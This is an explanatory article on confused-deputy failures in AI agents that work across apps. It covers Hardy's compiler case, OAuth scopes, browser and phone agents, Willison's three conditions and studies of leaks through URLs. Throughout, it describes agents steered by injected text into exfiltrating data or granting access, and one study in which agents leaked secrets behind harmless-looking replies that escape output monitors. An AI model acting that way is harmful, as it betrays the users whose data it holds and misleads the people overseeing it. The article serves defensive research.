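# Confused-deputy failures in AI agents that work across apps

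## What is a confused deputy, and why does the name fit AI agents?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has its own permissions, such as permission to write to a file, read a mailbox or reset a password, and, at someone's prompting, uses them for a party who should not benefit. The program is a deputy because it acts for others, and confused because it cannot tell which of its permissions it should use, or for whom. The term comes from an incident on a commercial computing service in the 1970s. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step by operating other software. An agent that works across a person's apps may be able to read their mail, files, contacts and screen, and also to send messages and type into forms. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent, for instance by emailing that person, has some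 chance of getting it to move private data from one app to another.

### The compiler and the billing file

The original story comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He called it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics about which language features people used, in a file called STAT in SYSX. To write to that file, the compiler needed a permission called a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored.

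Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found that it could, and opened the file. Neither checked whether the customer was allowed to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

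Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with a right to write there might legitimately ask for it, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, and became wrong, without anyone changing it, when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission.

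Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its present task needs, limits the damage a confused deputy can do but doesn't prevent the confusion. Suppose the engineers had let the compiler write to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. The billing file would have survived, but a customer could still have named STAT and wiped out the statistics, a point Hardy leaves to the reader in a parenthesis.

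### Ambient authority and capabilities

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources": the customer who ran it and the home files license. Both kinds of request contained only a file name, so the compiler could not tell the operating system which authority a given request relied on.

This sort of permission is usually called ambient authority. It applies to anything a program names, and the request doesn't show on whose behalf the program is acting. Ambient authority arises easily with access-control lists, the common way of protecting files. The system keeps a list of who may read or write each file and checks whoever makes a request against that list. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, retells the case in these terms but makes it harder to fix. In this version, the compiler records each job's processor time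 in the billing file, so nobody can simply take away its permission to write there. The system checks only whether the compiler may write to the billing file. Because it may, the customer's debugging output overwrites the bills.

To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by specifying whether it was acting on its license or on the customer's authority. If it was using the customer's authority, a request to open BILL would correctly fail. This soon proved insufficient, because some programs needed more than two hats and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

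He preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants a stated right over it. Under this scheme, Tymshare would have given the compiler one token, for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a token for the output file instead of a file name, so the request would carry its own authority. The compiler would write the statistics with its own token and the debugging output with the customer's, so it would not confuse its authority with the customer's. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no token for it to pass. Most programmers have used something similar. The UT Austin slides give the example of a file descriptor, the handle that an operating system returns when a program opens a file.

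Hardy had a professional interest in capabilities, as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was based on them, but later writers have supported his technical point. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists the belief that access-control lists and capabilities are formally equivalent among three common misconceptions. The two schemes differ in how a program with several permissions picks the one it is using, and the compiler's error was in that choice. The belief has some appeal because a single grid of users against files can describe who may do what under either scheme, but the grid does not record how a program chooses between its permissions.

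### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools with their descriptions. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use, and the software carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authorization has to happen when the model makes a tool call, for harmless-looking reads as well as writes. Many agents also have connectors, which give them access to outside services such as mail, files or a calendar.

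In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model picks its next action based on the user's request, the history of actions so far with their results, and any memory saved from earlier sessions. An outsider can easily add to the history, because once the agent opens an email, the history includes whatever the sender wrote. Untrusted content is text or images that may have come from someone other than the user or operator. Prompt injection means instructions placed in untrusted content that the model follows as if they came from its user.

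The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent it because databases let them mark a value as data, and a database will never run such a value as a command. A language model has no such division. It processes everything as one run of text, from which it predicts the next piece. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to respect the label, but in David C's view the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He is more pessimistic than Hardy, since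 he thinks designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging.

AI agents resemble Hardy's compiler closely but not exactly. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's choices are probabilistic and depend on how its input is worded, while a conventional program follows fixed rules. An agent's authority may also come from several sources, including the user, the company that deployed it, other agents and the services it connects to. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output. This last difference probably matters most for agents that work across apps. At Tymshare, the bad input was entered as a file name, so the engineers knew where to look for it.

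### When the person asking has no access

*DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents may do with delegated authority, describes the confused-deputy problem as one where an agent can be led to use its user's authority "on behalf of another party or purpose". Researchers use the name for two rather different failures, one in which the agent serves another party and one in which it serves another purpose.

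Hardy's customer had no right to the billing file and got at it through a program that did. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for failures of this kind and give a formal condition. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where a pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

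the user being the authenticated person who started the task. Their example is an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission to open the human-resources database. The agent has it, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee reads the salaries through it. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions and not its own, which is in effect Tymshare's change of hats.

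Agents can also do this to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask another agent that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. Developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so the second agent is unlikely to refuse.

On 1 June 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported a large case of this kind, in which attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's. Meta (2026) had announced a worldwide rollout of the assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March. It could answer questions and take some actions, including resetting passwords, and Meta had begun offering it to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in to their accounts. A video that the attackers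 circulated showed one of them asking the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which was enough to set a new password.

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, with 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it. The total is more likely a maximum than a minimum, although some coverage, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reported "at least" 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound because some people who reset a password through the tool may have been the rightful account owners. SecurityWeek applied the same reasoning to the full total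 in *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in a separate code path, which didn't check whether the email address a requester gave matched the one on the account. Reset links went to strangers as a result, and they could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Meta switched the tool off the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and required a security check on the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address check before restoring the tool.

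Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared chatbots of this kind to human support staff whom fraudsters talk into handing over accounts. If Meta's account is right, the comparison overstates what the attackers did, because they only had to ask. Even so, the incident still fits Hardy's category, since the code at Tymshare also did what its programmers meant it to do. In both cases, a system with power over other people's records acted on a stranger's request, and no step checked whether the stranger was entitled to what they requested. The formal condition needs one adjustment to fit Meta's case. It assumes that the requester has logged in, but a recovery tool exists for people who cannot log in, so Meta's address check had to serve in place of a login.

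### When the user has access and someone else steers it

Most of what follows concerns a different failure, in which the user has access and a third party's text steers how the agent uses it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment. The agent hands the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the order. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the call began with the sender of an email and went beyond what the user had asked for.

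This case does not meet the formal condition. The user is allowed to read that inbox, forward mail from it and make payments, so (user, target) ∈ R at every step and the first half of the condition is false. Switching the agent to the user's authority would not help, because the agent already acts with that authority. The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

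Siu and colleagues class this failure as indirect prompt injection and give it its own two-part test. Input from an unauthenticated source, such as a stranger's email, must have functioned as the instruction that led to the action, and the action must fail to serve the user's objective. The second part is needed because people often want an agent to follow outside text. Someone who asks for help with a recipe from a website wants the agent to use the oven temperature the website gives. But if an agent summarizing customer emails forwards customer records because of an instruction in one of them, the forwarding does nothing for the summary, so the test correctly counts it as an injection.

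The test works less well when outside text changes a step the task already needed. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, and the recipe page contains text telling the agent which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, since only the user should make that choice. But the source-authorization clause in their overall definition of a secure action accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective. Buying the ingredients does, so the clause would allow the purchase. Cases like this could be common for an agent that moves information between apps all day. The framework also has a rule that data may flow only between pairs that R permits, which might catch a leak that the test misses if someone has written down in advance which recipients may have which data.

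The simpler condition might still work if the outsider takes the user's place. The sender of the email has no access to the inbox and the agent does, so both parts of the condition are met and the case resembles Hardy's. That is probably why the old name still feels right. But substituting the outsider requires knowing whose text caused the action, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

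*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak data after automatically previewing a web link, describes the confusion differently. In the traditional case, according to the paper, it is unclear which principal (a party whose authority counts) the deputy serves. An agent of this kind is fairly clearly working for the user, but what the user intended is ambiguous. The user's request to fetch a page and an instruction inside the page both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell that the user wanted the first and may never have seen the second.

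This makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply. Capabilities protect the compiler because a customer who designates a file must also supply the right to write to it. An email that steers an agent supplies no rights, but it doesn't need to, because the agent already holds the user's. Surapani and colleagues argue that a strict form of capability discipline, in which each component can use only the authority that came with a reference it holds, would prevent confused deputies. In their review of 89 sources, they found no framework that enforces this discipline from end to end, and they concede that a capability as broad as access to an email service still grants too much. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that a monitor that checks capabilities, but not the content or quantity of what passes, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and that outsiders can observe. Outgoing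 email is an obvious candidate for such a destination when an assistant's job includes writing to people outside the company.

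## What access do AI agents hold across a person's apps?

An agent can leak only the data it can access, which depends on how the user has connected it to their apps. Some agents use connectors, which call a service such as Gmail or Slack directly. Others work in a web browser, on sites where the user is already logged in. Phone and desktop agents read the screen, then tap or type as a person would. Many products combine these methods.

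### Connectors and OAuth

A connector gives the model a list of tools. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives the example of a calendar connector, whose tools might include "retrieve events", "create event" and "edit event". The connector's software, not the model, holds the access to the calendar.

Agents usually get this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. The IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), a draft extension of the standard, follows the usual sequence. The program requests authorization from the account's owner, typically through a page on the provider's site that lists the access requested. If the owner agrees, the program receives a grant, a temporary proof of approval. It exchanges the grant for an access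 token at the provider's authorization server and attaches the token to later requests.

Each token has one or more scopes, which determine the operations it permits. Scopes tend to be broad, though narrower ones are possible and are covered in a later section. Permission to read mail usually covers every message in the mailbox, including future ones, and permission to send mail usually covers any recipient. If someone wants help with one invoice, the scope doesn't restrict the agent to that invoice. The mail provider, like the payment service described earlier, can check the token but not whose words prompted the request.

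Access tokens tend to be short-lived, often lasting about an hour. But many providers also issue a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token may work for months, or until someone revokes it. If a person connects their mailbox for help with one trip, the agent may still have access long after they get home.

### Connectors that change after approval

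The tools behind a connector can also change. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed in some way. Its study, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, counted much more than changes in access rights, including new tools, rewritten tool descriptions and changes in the inputs a tool accepts. Antipov (2026), *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, a Russian news report of 21 July on the study, ran under a headline saying that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their access rights within six weeks.

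Changes to permissions themselves were rarer. Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes over the period. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Dropbox's went from none to 8, and Brex's gained 16. If PromptArmor counted all of these the same way, these three companies account for 57 of the 86.

New tools may matter more than wider scopes, because a program normally has to ask the user again before it gets a wider scope, but a new tool that fits within an existing scope needs no new approval from the provider. PromptArmor found that 21 connectors with only read tools gained tools that can create, edit or delete content, some of which can send messages to outsiders. Google Drive's connector grew from 35 tools to 47, including new ones for deleting, sharing and overwriting files. According to PromptArmor, users and administrators rarely get a notice or a new consent request for such changes.

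The 37% figure probably understates how often an established connector changes. The two directories listed a combined 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so the 2,517 connectors must include many that were added during that period and had less time to change.

PromptArmor also observed a new kind of access when ChatGPT introduced a field in which a connector's maker can write instructions that go directly into the model's input. By the end of June, 283 connectors used the field, most of them to help the model operate the connector. Aleph used it to instruct the model to file a feedback report whenever a tool gave poor results, and PromptArmor notes that such a report could include the user's sensitive data. Connectors may also pass data on to other services. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory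 and found that 189 appeared to pass requests to a second AI service.

### Browser agents and logged-in sessions

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request to keep the person logged in. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie. The agent has no separate token and no scope limiting what it can do, so within the session it can do more or less anything the user could do by clicking. On a typical site, that includes reading old messages and changing account settings.

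Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading pages on another, so an untrustworthy online shop can't read the webmail open in the next tab. An agent using the browser can read both tabs, because this rule restricts websites, not the browser's user. If the agent copies a paragraph from the webmail into a form on the shop's site, the activity on each site looks like ordinary use.

A US appeals court has taken a similar view of whose access this is. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can search Amazon, compare prices and place orders from a customer's account. Amazon called this unauthorized access, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit lifted in August 2026. According to *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (Ji, 2026), the court held that the person accessing Amazon was the customer, who used their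 own account and a tool of their choice. The decision settles little about an agent that a third party has steered, which would send Amazon the same cookie as an agent following the customer's instructions.

### How a phone agent gets around app isolation

Phones separate programs more strictly than most desktop computers do. Android gives each app its own system identity and private storage, so a game cannot open a banking app's files. An app must request access to shared resources such as contacts, photos or location, and the system prompts the user for permission. iPhones work broadly the same way.

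An agent that operates the screen works in a loop. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that run on a computer connected to an Android phone. The user types a task. The agent requests a screenshot, often numbers the buttons in it, and sends the image to a model along with the task and the actions taken so far. The model replies with an action, such as tapping item 3 or typing a word. The agent converts this into touch coordinates or keystrokes, the phone carries them out, and the agent takes another screenshot. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished, something fails, or the agent reaches its step limit. Some agents read a structured list of what is on the screen, either alongside the image or instead of it.

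The agent can read private data from an app's screen without breaking into its storage. Apps routinely display such data because their developers assume that the phone's owner is looking. The agent may not need the contacts permission either, since it can open the contacts app, read a number and type it into a messaging app. Android limits what one app can take from another, but the agent gets around those limits by operating the apps as a person would. Researchers have measured how much data leaks this way, as a later section describes.

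Desktop agents run much the same loop with a mouse and keyboard. They can often access files directly too, since desktop systems generally let a program read most of what its user can.

### Accessibility services, debugging links and system permissions

An agent needs special access to see and tap inside other apps. Many phone assistants get it through Android's accessibility services, which exist for people with disabilities. A screen reader for a blind user has to read other apps' text, and a tool for someone who can't use a touchscreen has to press other apps' buttons, so a program with this access can do both. *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险,手机智能助手应该怎么用?*, a Legal Daily article on the privacy risks of phone assistants, found that some assistants asked users to turn the services on, others had them on by default, and a few offered no way to turn them off. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*,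 describes a Chinese study of six phones in which assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some of the phones switched the services off after each task, while others turned them on to hail a taxi and left them on.

The agents that Zhang and colleagues examined instead use the Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool that lets a computer send commands to a phone over USB or Wi-Fi once the owner has enabled debugging. It can take screenshots and send taps, and it also gives access to things that never appear on screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as battery history, notification logs and background processes.

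Gu and colleagues gave coding agents this link and no screenshots, and compared them with agents that work from the screen. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, the best coding agent completed 71.8% and the best screen-based agent they could rerun completed 69.3%. They then wrote 45 kinds of task to suit the command line, such as finding out whether anyone had texted during yesterday's meetings, which takes both messages and a calendar. The coding agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these and the screen-based agents 22.2% to 33.3%. No screen-based agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that combined several apps. The gap may be smaller in daily use, because the tasks favour the command line and test devices often allow commands that an ordinary phone would refuse. Still, an agent with this kind of link could combine data from several apps without the owner seeing any activity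 on the phone's screen.

Agents that come with the phone, such as Xiaomi's XiaoAi and Samsung's Bixby, have the deepest access, because manufacturers can give them permissions that no app from a store could obtain.

### The Doubao phone

Doubao, an AI assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, came built into the Nubia M153, a phone made by the Chinese manufacturer ZTE that went on sale on 1 December 2025. On a spoken command, the assistant could switch between apps to book things, place orders and answer messages. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, by Lv, Li and Zheng, reported that the phone was initially for developers and people in the industry.

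Doubao had the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to any app on the phone. Manufacturers usually reserve it for their own system software. Press accounts say this permission also allows a program to read the screen, but Android controls that separately. Doubao could do both without needing anything from the apps.

Several apps blocked the Doubao assistant within days. WeChat, the messaging and payments app that most people in China rely on, logged users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Its owner, Tencent, said that it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security controls. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked it. Doubao stopped operating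 financial apps on 6 December, according to Yang (2026) in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*.

Doubao's team denied any hacking. The team said the assistant could use the permission only after the user authorized it, would not make payments or complete identity checks for users, and did not store screen content in the cloud for training. Screen images did leave the phone, however. Sacks cites an industry expert who says the assistant uploads an image for each step so the model can plan, but does not keep it on the server. One owner posted a video of their bank balance appearing in Doubao on their other devices.

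The user's consent is a reasonable defense against the charge of hacking. It is a weaker response to the banks, which according to Sacks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. Agreeing to let an assistant operate one's apps also does not mean agreeing to whatever a message on the screen might cause it to do.

Others thought app companies were blocking agents to protect their business. If an assistant goes straight to the cheapest taxi, the user doesn't see the app's advertisements, and whoever runs the assistant may end up choosing the taxi company. McCullough (2026), writing for Google's Android team in *The Intelligent OS*, told developers that success was shifting from getting users to open an app to getting their tasks done. That shift is bad for apps that earn money while users have them open. At a legal seminar reported by Ning (2026) in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, two lawyers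 said that commercial interest was the most realistic reason for blocking agents and that security was often just the stated reason. Other speakers replied that platforms had legitimate security concerns, especially in finance.

### Must the app agree as well as the user?

Chinese standards conflict on whether an agent needs an app's permission as well as the user's. In April 2025, the China Software Industry Association's *移动互联网服务可访问性安全要求* (2025), a standard on access to mobile services, required agents to get permission from the app first and then from the user ("dual authorization"). It also said that phones should not let agents use accessibility permissions to read screens and simulate taps. Six months later, the same association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a standard on agents' behaviour, said that apps should not demand authorization beyond the user's, though it also said that agents should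 not make payments or change passwords.

On the day the Doubao phone went on sale, another standards body issued guidelines under which agents must not imitate a user to get past an app's verification. Yang writes that guidelines from that month were the first to establish dual authorization, but the April standard already contained it. On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order in what Yang describes as the first unfair-competition case involving an AI agent. Yang reads the order as judicial support for dual authorization.

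Ji disputes that dual authorization is a general rule. No statute requires it, and courts developed it case by case from a broad clause in competition law. Ji argues that the rule could make it unlawful for an agent to press a button that its user may lawfully press. Ji prefers the test in the 2025 revision of the law, which forbids businesses from obtaining each other's data by improper means such as fraud or evading technical protections. An agent that kept operating an app after the app had blocked it could still fail that test.

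On 6 November 2026 China's industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that it calls for risk assessments and for app developers to declare whether they allow agents to call their apps. Work on a mandatory national standard has also begun, according to Yang.

ByteDance already had a system for such declarations when it released a consumer version of the assistant in September. Developers can allow or refuse automation for a whole app, for particular pages or for particular actions. According to ifeng's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), for the first 30 days the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, it could gradually extend to any app whose developer had not refused.

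By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). Tencent's companies accounted for 65 and Alibaba's for 23. The published list gives no reasons, but it suggests that both motives played a part. Competition seems a likely reason for the rival chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, and for a Tencent game. The list also includes two large banks, which are less threatened by competition from ByteDance and more exposed to fraud. A refusal keeps the assistant from reading an app's data or sending anything through the app, but only because ByteDance's software follows the list. INJECT_EVENTS still covers every app on the phone.

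## How does outside text make an agent carry data from one app to another?

An agent with access to several apps leaks data only when four steps occur, each of which is also part of its ordinary work. Suppose someone connects an agent to their mail and files and asks it to summarize the morning's messages.

First, the agent reads something an outsider wrote, in this case an email. As Microsoft (2025) points out in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, the text could also come from a web page, a shared document or a tool's output, and it may be invisible to the user, for example white text on a white background. Some outside text arrives without anyone asking for it, because many assistants fetch a preview of any link that comes up in a conversation. The preview can include a description of the page that human visitors never see.

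Second, the software combines the email and the user's request into a single text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls the result an authority mismatch. A page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains, but not what the agent's task is. The injected text doesn't need to look like an order to ignore the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attempts increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception fraudsters use on people.

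Third, the model proposes a tool call that reads private data from a second app, such as a contract in the user's files. The software carries out the call and adds the contract to the text the model reads next, which also contains the stranger's email.

Fourth, the model proposes another call, which sends part of the contract somewhere the outsider can read it. The agent then finishes the summary. The model copies the data from one tool's output into another tool's input, so the two apps never communicate with each other.

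### Why every app's own check passes

The file service receives a request to read a file, and the mail service receives a request to send a message. Each request comes with a valid token whose scope covers the operation. As the previous section explained, scopes don't limit an agent to the task at hand. The mail service also has no record that the agent just opened a private file. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' connectors, warns that such leaks are hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals them.

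By contrast, a check was missing from a mock medical assistant built by Quarkslab, a security company. The assistant's tool fetched the records of whichever patient number the model supplied, so a logged-in patient could get somebody else's records by asking for them. Telling the model to serve only the logged-in patient stopped that request, but a file containing hidden instructions got around the rule. Quarkslab fixed the problem in the tool, which now compares the patient number with the person logged in.

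That fix works because the patient had no right to the other records. It would not stop the leak from files to email, because the contract belongs to the user.

### The invoice inbox, step by step

The hypothetical invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, outlined in the first section, shows how information gets lost along a longer chain.

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The authority is the user's, and the agent exercises it with a credential for the mailbox. The task requires only reading, but unless someone has issued a read-only credential, that limit exists only in the wording of the request.
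2. The agent opens a message from an outsider, who has no authority over the inbox beyond being able to send mail to it. Once the message is in the model's input, the agent loses track of which words have the user's authority behind them.
3. The message contains a request for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment. The outsider still has no authority, but the agent has the user's. If the model takes up the request, it becomes part of the task.
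4. The agent hands the job to a second agent, which has access to finance tools, and leaves out the read-only limit. The second agent may have no way to recover the limit if all it receives is the first agent's description of the job.
5. The second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, which shows who is calling but not which task the call belongs to, and the payment service carries out the order.

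The outsider never obtains a credential. The second agent makes the origin harder to trace, but the failure can happen without it, because a single agent with permission to send mail could forward the invoices right after step 3. Passing on the read-only limit at step 4 would not stop a single agent from doing this.

Surapani and colleagues recommend evaluating two records together whenever an agent calls a tool: one of who delegated authority to whom, and one of where each piece of content came from and where it may go. A credential contains at most part of the first record. The second would have shown that the payment order originally came from a stranger.

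### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick way to tell whether a set of apps is open to this kind of leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data out.

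Whoever wrote the content can steer an agent that meets all three conditions into sending them private data. An outsider cannot steal data this way if any one of the conditions is missing.

The conditions apply to the agent as a whole, so an app that is harmless alone can supply the missing one. Suppose an agent can read a person's private notes and send email, but cannot read incoming mail. It reads only what its user wrote, so no stranger can steer it. The user then connects a restaurant review app, which holds nothing private and cannot send anything. Anyone can write a review, so the agent can now read a stranger's text, open the notes and email them out. The review app's permission screen would probably mention only reviews.

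Willison particularly worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) adds that people without technical training may not recognise that each new tool can put them at greater risk. Companies can't rely on keeping their networks separate, because an agent connected to servers on two networks can carry data between them.

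Few connectors could cause the problem alone. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that supply connectors' tools. It found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that has network access. At most 89 servers, about 7%, could meet all three conditions, and the true number is probably lower. But these counts don't reflect how many people use each server, and some of the most useful connectors are among the riskiest. A typical mail connector reads private messages, brings in text from strangers and sends replies. A user's connectors can also come to meet all three conditions without the user adding a new one, since some read-only connectors later gain tools that send messages.

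Meeting the conditions makes a leak possible but not certain. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract data from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Willison is reluctant to rely on refusals because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

Willison's third condition has to be read fairly broadly. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm's account of testing several unnamed browser agents, sorts dangerous data movements into four kinds. Three roughly match Willison's conditions. The fourth is movement from the agent back into websites the user visits, as when an agent logs its user in to an attacker's account.

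An agent that changes settings in a user's own account can allow data to leave it later. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked browser agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to summarise a page about exporting billing data. A note on the page presented an access review as unfinished. The agents followed the link and approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the agents registered an outside web address to receive the account's billing events from then on.

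With no defence in place, the agents completed the unwanted action in all 73 attack runs. They never attempted it in 92 runs with a harmless note. Hossen's test service required no login or extra confirmation, so the attack might be harder on a real service. The agent did not need to send any private data itself in either scenario. On a real service, the third party could collect the data after the agent had stopped running, and a monitor that checked only for data leaving during the task would miss it.

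### How the data gets out

Willison describes the ways for a tool to pass information out as "almost limitless", though most belong to a handful of classes.

The most obvious way is for the agent to send the data in an email or chat message to someone who shouldn't have it. The source and receiving apps may even be the same, as when a stranger's direct message leads an agent to reveal other conversations in its reply.

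An agent can leak private data by writing it to a place the outsider can already read, such as a shared document, without sending anyone a message. Microsoft gives the example of a public code repository, and *MCP-38* includes logs that an attacker reads later.

A third class of channel is the values inside tool calls. A search tool takes a search term and a booking tool takes a name, and the service behind each one receives whatever the model enters. Trail of Bits found that even an ordinary web search could carry data out. Microsoft also describes a narrower channel, in which the agent reveals a single bit by making a call or not, provided the outsider can observe the effect.

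Web addresses can carry data too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page gives the site the full address, which the site commonly logs. If the address contains a private detail, the site's owner can read it in the logs. An agent can therefore send data to a site by opening a page. An app can also send the data without anyone clicking, because it has to request a web image from its address to display it. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can request a preview as soon as a link appears, and PromptArmor notes that this makes the same type of network request as a click.

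An agent with no tool for contacting outsiders may still meet Willison's third condition if its replies to its own user appear in an app that loads images or previews links. Limiting requests to well-known sites helps, but OpenAI cautions that many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so the data may end up at a different address from the one that was checked.

### The Silent Egress experiment

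Lan and colleagues measured how often an agent leaks data through a web address after previewing a malicious page. They built an assistant that automatically previewed links and could make web requests, and ran it on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the page contained instructions to send out a secret that the researchers had placed in the model's input. They counted a run as a leak if the attacker's server received at least one request.

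The experiment varied the position of the instructions (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in pieces. The agent leaked the secret in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), with 30 runs for each of the 16 combinations. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user was harmless, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed the leak.

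When the instructions were to send the secret whole, the agent leaked it in 238 of 240 runs, and the position of the instructions made almost no difference. When they were to send it in pieces, the agent leaked it in 185 of 240. Lan and colleagues argue that splitting a secret helps it get past filters that inspect one request at a time. This is plausible, but one of their measurements looks wrong. For split secrets, they report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but in at least one of the first three requests in only 15.8%. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because it includes every run counted in the first.

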